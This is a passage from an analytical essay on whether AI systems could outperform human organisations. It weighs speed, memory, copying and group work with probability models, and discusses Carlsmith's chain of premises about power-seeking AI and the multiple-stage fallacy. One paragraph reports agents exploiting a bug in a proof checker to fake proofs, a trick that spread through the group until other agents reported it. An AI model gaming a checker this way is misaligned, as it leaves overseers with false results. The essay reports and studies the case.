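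Other biologists thought the claim was exaggerated. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises a widely shared post, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, which argued that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. That takes laboratory work, which people still did in this case. A search ten times larger might have produced 190 reports, but the same laboratory would have had to choose which to test.

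### Human organisations as rivals

Human groups already do things that no individual can. In a 2010 paper that Sotala discusses, Bach argued that companies, governments and universities are intelligent agents, more powerful than any one person. He thought AI would make these organisations more powerful without changing what kind of thing they are.

Sotala replied that organisations have weaknesses that AI might lack. Hiring more people lets an organisation do more at once but doesn't make anyone think faster. Organisations use methods such as peer review to correct individual biases, but they also suffer from groupthink. They become less efficient as they grow, and small interest groups inside them can divert them from their original goals.

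The disjunctive argument can succeed even if Bach is right, because a difference of degree can be large enough to meet its threshold. For example, an AI group with ten times the output of a good human team could meet it even if the difference isn't qualitative. His objection is a bigger problem for arguments that draw conclusions about humanity from comparing AI with a single human. It also suggests that existing organisations will be the first to use AI groups, so the humans in the comparison may have them too.

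The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a related argument in his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, which Sotala quotes at length in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*. Vinding holds that an isolated human is hardly more capable than an isolated chimpanzee, and that thirty humans without the knowledge of earlier generations would have about as little control over the Earth as thirty chimpanzees. People have a modest ability to learn from each other and pass knowledge on, and millions of them using it together built computers and flew to the Moon. An AI that matched one person would therefore, he argues, match only a tiny part of the human society it had to compete with, and would do better to trade with that society than to try to replace it.

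Vinding adds that much of the knowledge that keeps an economy running isn't written down. The workers on an oil rig know how to turn its knobs and handles, and an outsider could learn this only by trial and error.

The AI researcher Vadim Kosoy replied in a comment that an AI would start with humanity's accumulated knowledge. This is a good answer for written knowledge because, unlike Vinding's thirty isolated humans, language models already absorb it in training. Kosoy also thought that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its population, because communication and coordination are difficult.

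Sotala replied that the unwritten knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, at which AI was improving quickly. He expected businesses to install sensors and reorganise their work so that AI could learn what it needed. This seems plausible for warehouses and data centres, but it would take years in much of the economy, and until then an AI group would still need the people on the oil rig.

J Storrs Hall agreed that an individual AI would do best as a member of a community, but he thought the community might soon consist mainly of other AIs. To a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, waiting an hour for a person's work would feel like waiting six weeks, so it would hire another fast AI for any purely mental job. Hall imagined an AI community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, or about 3.3 times a year, which is about as fast as the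 world's AI hardware has been growing. But Hall's reply relies on speed and numbers as well as cooperation, so it doesn't show that cooperation would be enough by itself.

Vinding's argument is therefore strong if AI has to outperform humanity with all its tools and skills, and much weaker if AI only has to outperform a single firm. A firm also depends on the rest of society for electricity, computers and trained staff, but an AI group could buy the same things.

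### The collective route to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are scaling up existing methods, finding new methods, and AI that improves itself, and several could happen together. They measure superintelligence against large groups of human experts, so an organisation of AIs is an obvious candidate for superintelligence.

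The best support for this route is Vinding's own premise that organised humans achieve much more than isolated ones with the same brains. If that is true, organising AIs that each match a capable human should bring a similar gain without making any of them smarter. AI organisations could also grow far larger than human ones. If computing power grows as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then for each AI instance people can run today, they could run more instances than there are humans after a decade.

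This argument combines group work with copying. Matching the experts' hours would take 48,000 instances, and by 2027 the world should have ample hardware to run ten times that many. The instances could then waste 90% of their effort and still match the experts' hours.

The waste becomes a serious problem if it grows with the group. Suppose useful output rises only with the square root of the number of members, so a group must be four times as large to do twice as much. Matching the output of 48,000 fully efficient instances would then take 2.3 billion instances. The collective route depends heavily on which of these patterns is closer to the truth. The evidence so far comes from controlled comparisons with a handful of agents, a software project with 64 agents, and a search with 949 sessions but no comparison group.

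How much a large group adds probably depends on the kind of work. Waste should increase slowly as the group grows if the job splits into many parts and a test can show whether they fit together, as in a software rewrite. It should increase quickly if each decision affects all the others, because every member then has to keep up with the rest. Developing a new physical theory may be even worse, because one mind may eventually have to understand all of it.

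Without extra copies, better teamwork alone can't meet Genewein and colleagues' standard. They compare AI with experts who are already well coordinated, so an AI group of the same size would have little waste to avoid, and it would still have to finish in a tenth of the time. A real firm of 5,000 people is easier to outperform. An AI group of 5,000 with the same range of skills would do so just by wasting less effort, but it would produce ten times as much only if the firm wasted at least nine-tenths of its effort.

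## Putting a probability on the whole list

Better teamwork alone is unlikely to be sufficient if the threshold is high, and the value of speed, memory or copying depends heavily on the work. Someone can accept both points and still argue that at least one of the four is probably sufficient, without knowing which. The strength of that argument depends on how likely each one is to be sufficient, and on how much the four tend to be sufficient or insufficient together.

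### Four sources at 30% each

Suppose we have fixed a bar, and each source has a 30% chance of being sufficient to clear it. (The figure is only for illustration.) If the four are independent, so that the success or failure of one is no evidence about the others, the chance that all of them fall short is 0.7⁴, or 24%. So:

chance that at least one is sufficient = 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

If the sources aren't independent, the answer could be very different. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and each source is sufficient in 30 of them. If all four are sufficient in the same 30 futures, the chance that at least one is sufficient is only 30%. If the four sets of 30 overlap as little as possible, they cover all 100 futures, and the chance is 100%. The individual figures are compatible with any answer from 30% to 100%.

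The argument also depends on shared premises, mainly parity. If they have a 50% chance of being true, the 76% falls to 38%, and no number of extra sources could raise it above 50%. This calculation assumes that each source's 30% chance applies only if the premises are true. If the 30% figures already allow for doubt about parity, halving the total counts that doubt twice. Because each source needs the premises, a 30% chance overall means a 60% chance when they are true. The probability for the whole list is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 49%.

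Real lists are rarely so even. Suppose copying has a 60% chance, speed 30%, and memory and group work 5% each. The total is 75%, almost the same as before, but it depends mostly on copying. If copying turns out to give no advantage, the total falls to 37%, whereas the even list would still have 66% after losing any one source. A longer list helps less when one source is already strong. For example, copying might have a 95% chance on a large batch of separate, checkable calculations, and adding three more sources at 30% each would raise the total only to 98%.

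### When the sources share a cause

Now suppose all four sources depend on one uncertain condition, which has a 40% chance of holding. If it holds, each source has a 75% chance of being sufficient, independently of the others. If it doesn't, none of them can be sufficient. Each source still has a 30% chance overall (0.4 × 0.75), so a forecaster who estimated them one at a time would get the same numbers as in the independent case. But the chance that at least one is sufficient is now 0.4 × (1 − 0.25⁴), or about 40%. Going from one source to four adds only ten percentage points, compared with 46 when the sources are independent.

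Then we learn that memory is illusory. In the independent case, the chance that one of the other three is sufficient is 66%, down from 76% for the full list. With the common cause, the chance drops from 40% to 14%. Memory had a 25% chance of failing if the condition held and was certain to fail if it didn't, so its failure is evidence against the condition. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

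chance that the condition holds = (0.4 × 0.25) / 0.7 = 14%

Real conditions are rarely this absolute. In a milder version, each source has a 60% chance of being sufficient if the condition holds and a 10% chance if it doesn't, which again averages 30%. The table shows the chance that at least one of the remaining sources is sufficient.

| Sources found to be illusory | Independent | Mild common cause | Strong common cause |
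|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 60% | 40% |
| One | 66% | 42% | 14% |
| Two | 51% | 27% | 4% |
| Three | 30% | 13% | Under 1% |

The last row bears on the claim that AI will outperform humans "even if the others are illusory". The logic is sound, because if speed is sufficient, it remains so when memory, copying and group work fail. But finding that the others are illusory can be evidence that speed is too. With the strong common cause, learning that three sources fail reduces the chance that the last one is sufficient from 30% to less than 1%.

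How much one source's failure lowers the chance of the others also depends on why it failed. Suppose copying fails because copies of a model make the same mistakes. That problem is specific to copying and is little evidence about the common condition, so even with the strong common cause, the chance that at least one of the other three sources succeeds would still be 39%, not 14%. But if copying fails because nobody can shorten the experiments, a faster AI will probably run into the same obstacle.

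### What the four sources have in common

Sotala traced most of his advantages to hardware or to minds that are easy to modify. Speed and copying depend mainly on hardware, while perfect co-operation and the transfer of skills depend mainly on ease of modification. Better communication and a larger working memory depend on both. Speed, memory and copying therefore all depend at least partly on hardware, and ease of modification matters most for group work.

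An entry that would fail for a different reason from the rest can strengthen the disjunctive argument more than several entries that would all fail together. If speed, memory and copying share the strong common cause, but group work has an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one advantage holds is 58% instead of 40%.

Ease of modification has probably mattered less than Sotala expected. Copies of a language model have the same knowledge and usually pursue whatever goal their owner sets, although nobody fully understands how their weights produce this behaviour.

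Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that all grow with effective computing power, which makes a single common cause look more likely. But effective computing power grows for several reasons. If investment stopped rising, better chips and algorithms would still make existing AI cheaper to run.

A condition also links the sources only while we are unsure whether it holds. If we learned that it held in the strong example, the chance for the list would rise from 40% to 99.6%, and losing one source would then reduce it only to 98.4%. Companies already have enough hardware to run tens of thousands of instances. If the bar requires no more than that, doubts about future hardware growth are no longer much of a reason to expect speed and copying to fail together, though they still matter if the bar is as high as humanity with all its tools.

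Some hardware problems could affect several sources of advantage at once, even if the supply of chips keeps growing. Genewein and colleagues note that as models grow, moving data between memory and processors, or between chips, can take up most of the running time. That could slow each instance, make long texts more expensive to process and reduce the number of instances a machine can run. Governments could also restrict several advantages at once. A legal limit on computing power would reduce both speed and the number of copies, though it would have little effect on the knowledge existing models have.

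Another likely common cause is whether anyone can check the answers. All four sources give a much smaller advantage without a reliable check. An AI needs one to choose among many attempts, to pick out useful connections between fields, or to tell whether the parts of a shared job fit together. Someone who doubts that most valuable work is checkable should therefore lower all four estimates.

Genewein and colleagues describe a case in which the check failed. Researchers asked a group of agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Faster agents, or more of them, would have produced more false proofs. Good communication between the agents spread the trick but also helped some of them resist it. Those who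 resisted pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it.

### Counting one advantage twice

Running an AI faster and running more copies of it use the same chips. Suppose a company has enough chips to do the thinking of 100 people. It might run 100 instances at human speed or, if the software allows, 10 instances at ten times human speed. Multiplying a hundredfold gain from copying by a tenfold gain from speed would give the work of 1,000 people, which is more than the chips can do.

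The same mistake can affect probabilities. If a job divides easily into parts, speed and copying are sufficient in nearly the same futures, those with enough chips. If each has a 30% chance of being sufficient, treating them as independent gives a 51% chance that at least one is. But if they are sufficient in exactly the same futures, that chance is only 30%. Speed and copying deserve separate entries mainly for work that doesn't divide easily, where a faster AI still helps and extra copies may not.

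Group work depends on copying, because an AI group needs at least as many instances as the human team has members. Suppose there is a 60% chance of having the hardware for enough instances and, if the hardware is available, copying and group work each have an independent 50% chance of being sufficient. Each then has a 30% chance overall, and the chance that at least one is sufficient is 45%. Treating the two 30% chances as independent would wrongly give 51%. Counting the same evidence in full for both is a worse error. For example, the success of Anthropic's enzyme search can't justify a full increase in both estimates, because nobody knows how much the 949 sessions gained from co-operating.

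These calculations leave out futures in which no single source is enough but several are enough together. So if the disjunctive claim has a 40% chance of being true, the chance that AI clears the bar could still be much higher.

### How people judge "at least one"

In an experiment that the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, people chose which of two events to bet on. Most preferred to bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red than on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, with the marble put back each time. The second bet is slightly better, at 52% against 50%. When the choice was between the 50% bet and drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, most people chose the seven in a row, which has only a 48% chance.

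Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained the results in 1974. People start from the chance on a single draw, 10% or 90%, and don't adjust it enough for the seven draws. They therefore tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things happens and to overestimate the chance that all of them do.

*Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* quotes a draft in which Luke Muehlhauser used this finding, citing Tversky and Kahneman, to argue that people underestimate the probability of events that can come about by many paths, such as an intelligence explosion. People could make the same mistake with the four advantages. Someone who accepts 30% for each might still guess a total well below 76%. But the people in the experiment knew how many marbles were red and that each draw was independent, and nobody knows the equivalent facts about AI. A guess of 50%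 for the list might be an anchoring error or a sensible allowance for a common cause.

Tversky and Derek Koehler found the opposite effect in 1994. When they asked people for the probability that a death was due to natural causes, the average answer was about 58%. Other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to about 73%. Splitting a possibility into parts reminds people of cases they would otherwise overlook and makes each part easier to imagine.

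A detailed list of advantages could inflate an estimate in the same way. Suppose a writer splits each of the four sources into two independent parts, such as faster reading and faster thinking. To keep the total at 76%, each part needs a chance of about 16%. If the reader gives each part 25%, the total rises to 90%, even though the writer has added no new advantages.

TFD, in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, warns that small overestimates of many parts can produce a very large overestimate of the whole. With ten independent parts, for example, estimating each at 15% instead of the correct 5% raises the probability that at least one is true from 40% to 80%. In practice, people seldom do the calculation and just call the case disjunctive, which hides the overestimate. TFD's formula adds the probabilities, which is correct only when no two possibilities can be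 true together. Four sources at 30% would add up to 120%, so the formula can't apply to the list here.

### Chains, lists and the multiple-stage fallacy

Forecasters have argued more about chains of premises than about lists of alternatives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 argument about catastrophe from power-seeking AI is a chain of six, each with a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true:

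| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands its strategic position becomes feasible | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
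| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The disjunctive argument about machine advantage bears mainly on the first premise. Even if it raised that premise's probability from 65% to 90%, the product would rise only to about 7%, because the probabilities of the other five premises would stay the same.

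In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects to this whole way of estimating. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four of them, the same method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

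Yudkowsky thinks such estimates usually go wrong in three ways. Forecasters judge a late stage by what they believe today, instead of by what they would believe if every earlier stage had succeeded. They overlook possible other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so adding enough stages can make anything look unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, adds that Silver's sixth stage, a convention fight, never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates.

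The first of these errors applies to lists as well, because the 76% comes from multiplying four 70% chances of failure. The last of those should be the chance that group work fails if speed, memory and copying have already failed, which is 87% with the mild common cause above and 99% with the strong one. Ignoring a common cause therefore makes a list look too likely and a chain look too unlikely. Compared with independence, the strong common cause cuts the chance that at least one source is sufficient from 76% to 40% and raises the chance that all four are sufficient from 0.8% to 13%.

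Yudkowsky's harshest example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen at death can later be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on success at the earlier steps and knew of no other route likely enough to matter. He accepted that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, and thought people should trust such predictions less for that reason. But he pointed out that people often use the same method to estimate how many potential customers will complete each step towards a purchase, where it does much better than a single overall guess. This is a fair defence, but a business can measure each step on thousands of customers, and nobody can do that for future AI.

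Kaufman also gave a consistency test that works for lists. Someone who puts the chance of war at 50% can't also give 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China, unless the two wars would only happen together. Likewise, anyone who gives each of the four sources a 30% chance of being sufficient should directly estimate the chance that at least one is. If that estimate is 45%, either it is too low or the four sources are less independent than the 76% figure requires.

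*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about AI risk, shows how easily a long chain can mislead. Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being true, and someone divides it into 24 parts that must all be true. If they give each part 95% and treat the parts as independent, the total falls to 29%. To get back to 90%, they would have to give each part about 99.6%, which most people would find absurdly confident.

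One character in the dialogue applies the same point to people who list ways for AI to go wrong. A critic could have used their reasoning to argue that nobody would ever build a program that makes pleasing pictures, since it might fail at hands, birds, composition or colour. Such programs exist because the problems aren't independent, and a program that learns one tends to learn the others. The sceptic's list of bottlenecks that might each hold AI back needs the same correction. A commenter on the dialogue defended the multiplication rule itself, which is correct. The errors come from treating optional stages as necessary and from failing to update each stage's probability on the earlier ones.

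In 2011, Holden Karnofsky remarked that one can make any prediction sound like the product of indefinitely many conjunctions, which seems to agree with Yudkowsky. But he went on to say that he thought the usefulness of the Singularity Institute's work depended on many questionable things being true together. In *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, he attributed his disagreements with Tallinn less to computer science than to philosophy, including how to deal with conjunctions, and to intuitions about how people would use AI. For the Institute's work to be useful, more must be true than that AI is dangerous, so someone could consistently accept a disjunctive case for the danger and still doubt that the Institute would reduce it.

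Carlsmith anticipated most of Yudkowsky's objections. He warned that the number of premises might bias his answer and that a catastrophe could happen even if some of them were false. But he also warned that using fewer premises can hide requirements instead of removing them. He rewrote the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, although he admitted he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. A disjunctive argument can also hide requirements. For example, the phrase "copying is sufficient" can conceal the need for hardware, varied ideas and a reliable check.

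### Which way forecasters have erred

If people generally expect too little from AI, that is a reason to raise some of the estimates above. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and members of the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

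The forecasts were furthest off on mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026. He had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Even forecasts made in 2026 have dated quickly. In January, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model measured at that point could manage tasks of about five hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because there were few long tasks to test.

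Other reviews found smaller or opposite errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual result was 40.7%. Most of the other medians were fairly close, though the forecast for one cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of extremely rapid progress. By their measures, AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July 2026.

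The forecasts that were too low also share a cause. Scores in mathematics and programming both depend on the general pace of AI progress, and Todd says a big reason for his errors was uncertainty about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Ten forecasts that missed because of one wrong assumption about that trend are much weaker evidence of a general bias than ten unrelated mistakes.

The errors are most relevant to the parity premise, because the tests mainly measure whether AI can do a piece of work at all. They show much less about what extra speed or more copies would add. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. Together, these results are a reason to raise the probability of parity by more than the probability that any one advantage can overcome the bottlenecks. If the chance of parity rises from 50%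 to 70% and nothing else changes, the chance that the disjunctive argument succeeds rises from 38% to 53% if the sources are independent, but only from 20% to 28% with the strong common cause.
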